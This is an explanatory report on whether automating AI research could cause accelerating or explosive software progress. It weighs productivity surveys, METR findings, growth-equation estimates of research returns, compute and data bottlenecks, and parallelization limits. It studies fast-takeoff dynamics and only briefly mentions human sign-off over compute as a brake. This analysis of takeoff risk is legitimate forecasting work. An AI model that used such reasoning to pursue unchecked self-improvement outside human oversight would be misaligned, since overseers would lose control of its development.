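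In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a literal fourfold gain would make Anthropic's AI as valuable to the company as having technical staff who worked without AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He considered an effect of that size very unlikely.

Anthropic's statements about Mythos give another reason for doubt. By the formula Tadepalli used, quadrupling labour would more than double the pace of research even without extra compute. But according to METR, Anthropic put the overall speed-up "well short of" double in its report on the model. Kwa estimates that research would double in speed at a researcher uplift of about 3.5 times, and in July he thought this could be a year or so away.

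Most recently, Chan and colleagues reported that the share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% by August 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to track: the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of agents, and the allocation of compute.

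Even when AI does a large share of the work autonomously, the speed-up can be modest. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, they would finish only about 35% more projects in the same time. The true gain is probably larger because AI also helps people with their share, but the 26% figure isn't enough to calculate how much larger. The rapid rise from 1% to 26% is better evidence of where research is heading than of its pace in August.

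### Felt and measured speed

METR has its own reason to distrust surveys. In a 2025 trial, it had experienced programmers work on open-source projects they knew well and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports, but afterwards they believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

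Those programmers used the tools of early 2025, before agents could work alone for hours, so their slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026. Their misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them 119, and they thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers were wrong by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. The formula would then imply that research is about 1.7 times as fast, which fits better with what Anthropic wrote about Mythos. There is no particular reason to expect the same error at Anthropic, but the result depends heavily on its size.

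METR later collected more data, which it mentions in its February progress report, METR (2026). The results leaned towards a real speed-up, and METR thought that AI probably helped programmers more by early 2026. It could not say how much, because many programmers no longer wanted tasks that they might have to do without AI, and those who stayed in the experiment were probably the ones who benefited least. METR's more recent pilot avoided this problem by giving everyone AI.

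In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because few people took part and the answer options were too coarse.

### Signs outside the laboratories

Public results such as revenue can't be redacted, but they have other drawbacks. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, without either company having to grow faster than before.

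Researchers can also measure progress by what people achieve with AI. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made discoveries more frequent. Such records avoid the problem of saturated benchmarks, because a newly found vulnerability or proof is useful in itself. But a rise in discoveries would mainly show that models had become more capable or more widely used, which could happen even if a laboratory improved its models entirely through human effort and more chips.

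## If AI research were fully automated, would progress keep accelerating?

Progress might keep accelerating, but the evidence doesn't settle the question. Full automation would probably speed up AI research at once, because a developer could run millions of automated researchers. For progress to keep accelerating after that, each improvement would have to enlarge this workforce faster than the remaining ideas got harder to find. Most central estimates are slightly above the break-even point, but their margins of error extend well below it. The estimates also come from years when developers were rapidly adding chips, so they may overstate what software improvements could achieve alone.

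### How many researchers could a developer run?

AI models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are usually a little shorter than a word. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day, according to Chan and colleagues. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 (500,000) tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. The size of the automated workforce is then:

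10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is 20 million researchers, at a company that now employs thousands of people. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

The calculation assumes that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to research, leaving none for customers, and that a system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first such systems might need far more. If a model had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the computing power required to fall soon afterwards. They suggest, as a rough figure, that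 AI software might then double in efficiency every month or two, compared with about every six months when they wrote.

A one-off jump in the number of researchers would not produce lasting acceleration. If a laboratory went from 5,000 researchers to 5 million and stayed there, its progress would speed up at first and then slow down as it used up the easier ideas. To keep accelerating, it would need its workforce to keep growing.

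### The growth equation

Economists describe this contest between more researchers and harder ideas with an equation that Chan and colleagues apply to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A increases. λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate work or have to wait for one another. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

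Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

Extra labour raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. Something like this has happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where firms have needed many more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

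With human researchers, E grows only when companies hire. After full automation, it grows whenever the software improves. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. So E = kA, where k is a constant, and substituting this into the equation gives:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Whether progress accelerates now depends only on whether λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort:

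- If r is below 1, each improvement slows the next one down, and progress gradually fades.
- If r is exactly 1, the two forces cancel and software keeps doubling at a constant pace.
- If r is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the difference with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two copies write in three months, and the one after that takes 18, which four copies write in four and a half months. Progress is then slowing even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two copies finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

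### Two worked examples

For their main example, Chan and colleagues averaged estimates for three fields of AI from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and the exponent λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. For the first doubling they used 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

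If instead λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, then r is 0.8, the exponent is −0.2, and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | Months it takes if r = 1.39 | Months it takes if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Sixth | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine together | about 17 | about 75 |

In the first case, software becomes 512 times as good in 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start. In the second, the same improvement takes a little over six years, and progress slows to less than a third of its original pace. Software can therefore improve a great deal even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example with a faster start. If software were doubling every month when full automation arrived and r were 0.7, it would improve about 30-fold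 in the first year before slowing substantially.

The 17-month estimate also depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated work would probably keep the gain below twofold, and Ho and Whitfill call such values of λ unrealistic. They hope they can estimate the ratio r from their data more reliably than λ and β separately. But r only determines whether progress accelerates, while the timing depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. That is still fast, but the six-month difference comes from λ, which nobody has measured well.

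### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate r from the work of human ones. If software has been improving at a steady rate, then E^λ ÷ A^β must have stayed constant. This is possible only if λ times the growth of E equals β times the growth of A, which means that:

r = growth of software quality ÷ growth of research effort

Eth and Davidson's roughest estimate shows how r is calculated. A typical algorithm for large computing problems became 28% more efficient a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, which they advise readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

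Ho and Whitfill looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers to measure research effort and compared it with existing estimates of how fast software in each field had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but only the estimate for language models has a 90% interval entirely above 1.

Eth and Davidson started from Epoch AI's earlier estimates of r, which ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. They adjusted these upwards because most of the data left out improvements made after pretraining and new abilities that no efficiency measure captures, and each of these might double r. Their best guess was between 1 and 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. They concluded that a software-driven explosion was "at least decently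 likely" if people did not prevent it. The adjustments are as large as the differences between the fields, so the final range depends at least as much on their judgement as on the data.

The newest estimate is 1.07, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The paper measures efficiency gains mainly by how quickly the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen, and combines this with three estimates of training efficiency. Efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The formula divides the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second, or 0.92 by 0.86.

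| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | 1.2 or higher | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted for fixed chips | None given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

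Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the same ratio. It calls the evidence inconclusive but finds it plausible that returns are high enough for growth to accelerate, and concludes that "we should be prepared for this eventuality".

### Why the estimates could be wrong

The most serious problem with the historical estimate of r is that researchers had more chips every year. Some of the software gains in the data may have come from the chips, or may have been useful only because of them. The transformer, for example, brings large gains only when developers train at large scale. If such gains stopped once the supply of chips stopped growing, the historical estimate would overstate r for a software-driven explosion.

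Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the inputs to AI research. In a simple model where labour can partly replace compute, holding compute fixed then cuts r to a third of its value. All three of their central estimates fall below 1, with the one for language models dropping from 1.9 to about 0.6. Eth and Davidson only halved r, partly because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Dividing by three would have given them a range of roughly 0.3 to 1.3. The right correction depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting answers to that question from two versions of their model.

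Research effort is also hard to count. Counting only papers on language models leaves out relevant work in neighbouring fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", a design that owes much to computer vision. Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors instead of papers, but that would also leave out people in neighbouring fields. The omission distorts r only if the missing work grew at a different rate from the work counted. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research inside the companies, in which case the true r would be higher than the one they measured.

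They also tried measuring effort directly, using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. The growth rates they give imply an r just under 1, even before any correction for fixed compute. This method ignores what OpenAI learned from outsiders, so its estimate of r may be too low for the same reason.

### More researchers or better ones?

Most of these estimates measure training efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. The growth equation, however, depends on how much research labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. Running models more efficiently increases that labour directly, since halving the computing power each copy uses doubles the number of copies. Better training gives a developer a smarter model rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency,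 but call this "potentially questionable".

Tadepalli objects to treating the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable at all. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The objection could support either faster or slower progress. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, smarter models could speed up research by more than the equation allows. But a laboratory could also keep doubling its number of AI copies without getting the insight it needed, and intelligence may grow more slowly than efficiency.

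He therefore splits r into two parts. Efficiency is how much research each chip can do on tasks that AI can already handle, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Progress accelerates only if the returns on both exceed 1, because the slower one eventually limits the overall rate. Using METR's time horizons, he estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency, with returns of 1.07, is more likely to prevent acceleration.

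Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate one. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency growth. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so it doesn't answer the objection about compute.

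### Could acceleration sustain itself before full automation?

The equation above assumes full automation, but a partly automated laboratory also has a feedback loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether that loop is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

One analysis measures ability in points on Epoch AI's capability index and assumes an r of 1, since software and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. In this analysis, a threefold improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by about seven points. Finding the next threefold improvement in the same time takes about three times as much research effort. To keep progress from slowing, each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

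Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points would less than double research effort, so AI would speed up research, but not enough to keep it accelerating. They call the calculation very rough. If the engineers overestimate their gains, as the programmers in METR's trial did, the true figure is further below the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues also find that the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

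### The time between rounds of improvement

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery made every automated researcher slightly better almost immediately. In a real laboratory, an idea may not improve the automated researchers until someone has tested it, trained a new model and put that model to work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it changes how an intelligence explosion can unfold.

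If r stays above 1, the continuous equation predicts a singularity, meaning that software quality becomes infinite on a definite date. In the example with r = 1.39, that date is about 19 months after the start and less than two months after progress reaches ten times its original speed. Ord proves that no singularity can occur if every round takes at least some minimum time, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each one adds a finite amount.

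Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, halving each time, add up to two years, but the total for rounds of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on grows without limit. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers that doubled the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster machines, they would need one year for the next doubling and half a year for the one after, and computer speed would become infinite after four years.

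Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

A minimum time for each round of improvement makes a singularity less likely, but it is little protection against a fast takeoff. Suppose every round takes three months and the gains keep growing, so that the first round makes the software 2 times better, the second makes it another 4 times better, the third another 8 times, and so on. After two years the software would be about 69 billion times better, though there would be no singularity. Ord regards this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, as the normal result when returns are high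 and each round has a minimum length.

It also means that a few months of rising growth rates would not show whether a singularity was coming. A measure of intelligence could grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on forever without producing a singularity, though someone using the standard equation might infer from those first three months that one was approaching.

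Ord considers a path with several phases plausible. In it, progress is exponential while people do the research, then accelerates as AI takes over and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles at a steady exponential rate, much faster than when people did the research. It finally levels off as the possible improvements run out.

### Why infinity is not a forecast

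People who use this equation expect it to stop being accurate before the date when it predicts infinite progress, just as an equation for unchecked population growth fails when animals run out of food. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be vastly faster. The equation also places no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. As Ho and Whitfill put it, even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

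A measure can also become infinite without the system having unlimited abilities. For example, a perfectly reliable system would have an infinite average time before a mistake, but its share of correct answers would only be 100%. Ord notes that METR's time horizon behaves similarly. A model with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it could still be worse than people at other things.

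More importantly, r can't stay above 1 forever. A fixed stock of chips can perform only so many calculations, and there is a limit to how efficiently software can use them. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion (10^16) times more efficient after full automation before it reached effective limits. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

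Even the low end of that range allows about 20 doublings. In Chan and colleagues' example, nine doublings make research over ten times faster. If good ideas became scarce after only four doublings, research would by then be less than three times as fast as at the start.

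## Could compute, data or slow steps stop the acceleration?

Compute, data or slow steps could stop the acceleration, but nobody has shown that they will. In the standard growth equation, more AI researchers always mean faster progress. In practice, those researchers might have to wait for chips, for training runs to finish or for people to do the jobs that AI can't. Compute is probably the most serious of these limits, and the only direct attempt to measure it gave two opposite answers. In mid-2026, the feedback loop as a whole did not seem strong enough to sustain itself, although it was getting stronger.

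### Can thinking replace experiments?

Researchers who are short of chips can sometimes compensate by discarding weak ideas before testing them, or by trying ideas on small models first. If this works well, research labour and research compute are substitutes. If each is of little use without more of the other, they are complements, like pilots and aircraft.

Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, neither input can replace the other at all.

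Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula to combine research compute (K) and research labour (L) into total research effort (F):

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. If labour and compute have equal weight, research effort grows as the table shows when a laboratory multiplies its labour but keeps the same chips.

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
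|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to F = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L). As labour grows, 1/L shrinks towards zero, so F approaches 2K but never exceeds it. A thousand times as many researchers would not quite double the laboratory's research effort. Progress would speed up once and then slow down as ideas got harder to find. It could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because even a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion.

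With the same equal weights, a σ of 0.9 would raise the ceiling, letting research effort grow 512-fold before more labour stopped helping. So if labour and compute are complements, research can't accelerate forever on fixed chips, but there may still be a very large temporary acceleration.

If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but the feedback loop is weaker because the returns to research effort, r, shrink by compute's share of the work. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of two-thirds, so they cut their estimates of r to a third of their original value. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually do nearly all the work and r keeps its full value.

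### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to staff. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought far more compute per employee.

They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2023 to 2024). They took headcounts from a business database and chip prices from rental rates. Where company accounts didn't give wages, they used job advertisements and salary websites. They assumed that AI contributed no research labour in this period.

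They then measured compute in two ways. The first measure is the total calculation available for research, which gives a σ of 2.58. By this measure, labour substitutes easily for compute, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion.

The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the model allows. By this measure, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

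The two answers differ because they make different assumptions about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If small experiments remain informative as models grow, cheaper chips have let each researcher run many more of them. If useful experiments have to grow along with the models, the price of each one has risen faster than wages. Yet wages made up a shrinking share of companies' research spending, which suggests that companies cannot easily substitute staff for large experiments.

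Better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they also make the largest training runs more powerful in the same proportion, so on their own they don't let a laboratory run more experiments at the frontier.

Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed ratio doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To escape the compute bottleneck this way, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions, but accept that small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales.

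Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming the number of large experiments never changed. They warn that the resulting estimate "could be badly wrong".

The first version has better data but fails a simple check. If total compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs should have left σ about the same, but it fell to around zero. The first version's estimate also dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. That is slightly below the dividing line of 1, though the difference is within the margin of error.

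A laboratory could get a much better answer by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest doing this or, more easily, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Would the supply of chips really stay fixed?

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between running automated researchers and running their experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share started very low, but it can't keep growing at that rate without leaving fewer chips for experiments.

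Fixed chips could also make better algorithms less useful. Some methods help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms have become about 2.5 times more efficient a year at the frontier, compared with 1.5 times at small scale. They illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose training compute (T) limits how far better algorithms (A) can raise capability. If T stays at 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving A further does nothing until the developer gets more chips. Automated researchers could then make a series of discoveries and still have to wait for new data centres to benefit from them.

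The world's total AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Better models also bring in more revenue, which developers can spend on chips. This could raise the limit on compute, but only as fast as companies can build factories, power supplies and data centres. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An acceleration that depended on new construction would therefore probably take years, even if the AI research itself took months.

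### The jobs that AI cannot do

A small amount of human work can limit the speed of a whole project. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 90% of the work. If it works ten times as fast as people, it finishes its share in nine days. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project takes 19 days, a 5.3-fold speed-up. If AI works 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI finishes its share instantly, the project still takes ten days, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold.

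A tenfold speed-up would still fit a year's progress into about five weeks, but it would not keep growing. AI would have to take over half of the remaining human work to raise the ceiling to 20-fold, and nine-tenths of that work to raise it to 100-fold.

The calculation also assumes that every project needs the same amount of human work. A laboratory might choose projects that need less of it, or use many extra AI-run experiments in place of a person's judgement. In Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The tenfold limit applies when the bottleneck is absolute.

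Rapid automation could keep raising the maximum speed-up, which would double every six months if the human share halved every six months. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this possibility in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using an economic model with several connected fields of research. Progress in one field raises productivity in others. Better chips, for example, help software researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and that bottlenecks do not change this if automation advances fast enough.

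In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other fields produced a singularity within six years. This suggests that modest help from hardware research could matter a great deal. But Ord's work on generation times implies that the infinite growth in such a model shouldn't be taken literally.

It is also unclear whether the "fast enough" condition will be met, because nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, or for how long. The last tenth of the work may be much harder to automate than the rest, especially if it consists of choosing research problems, which models still do worse than experienced researchers.

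Cunningham and colleagues describe how partial automation could produce a temporary spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's compute use by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. AI can then save at most another 0.5 units until it learns to improve the other process. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast on the same chip.

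For a while, such a spurt could look just like the start of an intelligence explosion. To tell them apart, observers would need to know which parts of the training process AI was improving and how much further those parts could improve.

### Waiting for results

Some steps have to happen in order. A training run can take three months or more, and each stage depends on the one before. A developer with more chips can run more experiments at once, but a discovery that requires ten week-long experiments, each designed around the results of the last, will take ten weeks no matter how many researchers work on it.

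*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) extends this point to research in general. The essay summarises *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, a July 2026 paper by Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice. But doubling a laboratory's inputs may add almost nothing, because the second team may make the same discoveries as the first.

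The usual growth equation allows for some duplicated research but puts no ceiling on the speed of research. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

He therefore adds a limit on how much research effort people or AI systems can usefully apply at once. He calls the means of raising it "parallelization technology". It includes simulators that let engineers test many designs together and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly this technology improves:

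- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual predictions still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, research may settle at a faster pace without accelerating indefinitely.

Suppose each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers but raises the number who can usefully work at once by only 50%. The loop then has about 58% of its usual strength. An r of 1.39, which is enough for acceleration under the standard growth equation, falls to about 0.8, and progress gradually slows.

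Nobody knows whether 50% is too low. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-off jump in the size of a useful team. But copies also think alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI systems whose ways of thinking vary more than people's do.

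AI could also speed up research without enlarging the team. Each copy could become a better researcher and make fewer mistakes, which might shorten long sequences of experiments. More efficient training would also reduce some of the waiting, because a developer could reach a given level of ability with less computation.

Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably cause a technological explosion. He mainly objects to forecasts of when it would happen, because historical estimates of r contain almost no information about how well millions of researchers could work together. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. This would show when additional agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools could delay this.

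### Where models can get feedback

Models also need training data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Expert examples also become less useful, because people may struggle to show a superhuman system how to do better.

Developers have partly replaced this material by training models on problems whose answers a program can check. This method suits mathematics, programming and games, where an attempt can succeed or fail within seconds or minutes. It also suits much of AI research, where an agent can change a training method, run a small experiment and see whether the score improved.

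In biology, by contrast, getting a result may mean waiting for cells to grow or patients to respond to a drug, and the result may still be ambiguous. More computing power does little to shorten the wait unless scientists have an accurate simulation to use instead. Many social and commercial questions have the same problem, since the effects of a decision may take years to appear and nobody can rerun events to test the alternative.

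AI researchers disagree about how much progress depends on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the view that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. They think that filtering pretraining data more carefully may bring only a one-time gain, but that developers could keep expanding the supply of practice problems and perhaps automate their creation. Others think better algorithms mainly help models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage of data would matter less.

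The feedback loop could accelerate even if limited data held back most other fields, because it only requires AI to become better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish an acceleration in narrow abilities, such as programming and optimising algorithms, from one in the broad abilities that matter for the economy. They consider the narrow kind more likely in the near term. Software and mathematics might advance extremely fast while messier fields improved much more slowly.

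This would give society more time to adapt in some areas, but the separation might not last. A system that was very good at improving algorithms could find a way to learn from far fewer examples. Models could then progress faster in fields where each example is expensive, including biology.

Good feedback on an experiment also doesn't guarantee good feedback on the whole model. An agent can easily see whether a change improved text prediction, but it may take weeks of real use to find out whether people prefer the finished model.

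### Lossy self-improvement

This gap between a score and a useful model is central to *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. He expects AI to become essential to AI development, and even to automate much basic model research. But he thinks friction will reduce the potential gains from each cycle, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

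Lambert's first reason is that agents are best at improving one measure at a time, whereas leading researchers have to make many improvements work together. A general-purpose model needs to get better at programming without getting worse at writing or conversation. In his experience, over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance. An agent could therefore come within a few percent of a good benchmark score and still have nearly all the hard work left.

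Lambert also doubts that people can make use of ever more agents. A researcher can gain a lot by directing three or four, and some researchers can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. AI managers might think of the tasks instead, but he expects them to run short too, because similar models tend to suggest similar ideas.

Finally, the need for people to decide who gets the chips could slow the acceleration. Laboratories may let agents run cheap experiments freely, but Lambert thinks they are unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of compute without people involved. He considers this a smaller obstacle than the others. It is also partly a matter of policy, which a company afraid of falling behind could change.

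The evidence since March is mixed. AI has needed less supervision than the essay might suggest. By August, it was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human direction. METR also found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, which counts against a linear trend, although a one-time jump could explain some of the change.

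Other results fit Lambert's account better. The small model that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained beat the official version at calling software functions but was far worse at creative writing. METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training. Lambert's claim that AI will not produce the next major change in methods, comparable to the arrival of reasoning models, remains untested.

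### How strong is the loop now?

All these frictions affect one quantity: how much a more capable model helps researchers build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues combine them in a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

returns to research effort × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

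Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1. The calculation uses 1 for the first number, r. The second is the proportional gain in research effort for each point that a model gains on Epoch AI's capability index. The third is the number of points that a model gains when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient (2.7 because the calculation uses natural logarithms), which is put at about 6.5. The product is therefore above 1 if each index point raises research effort by more than about 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15.

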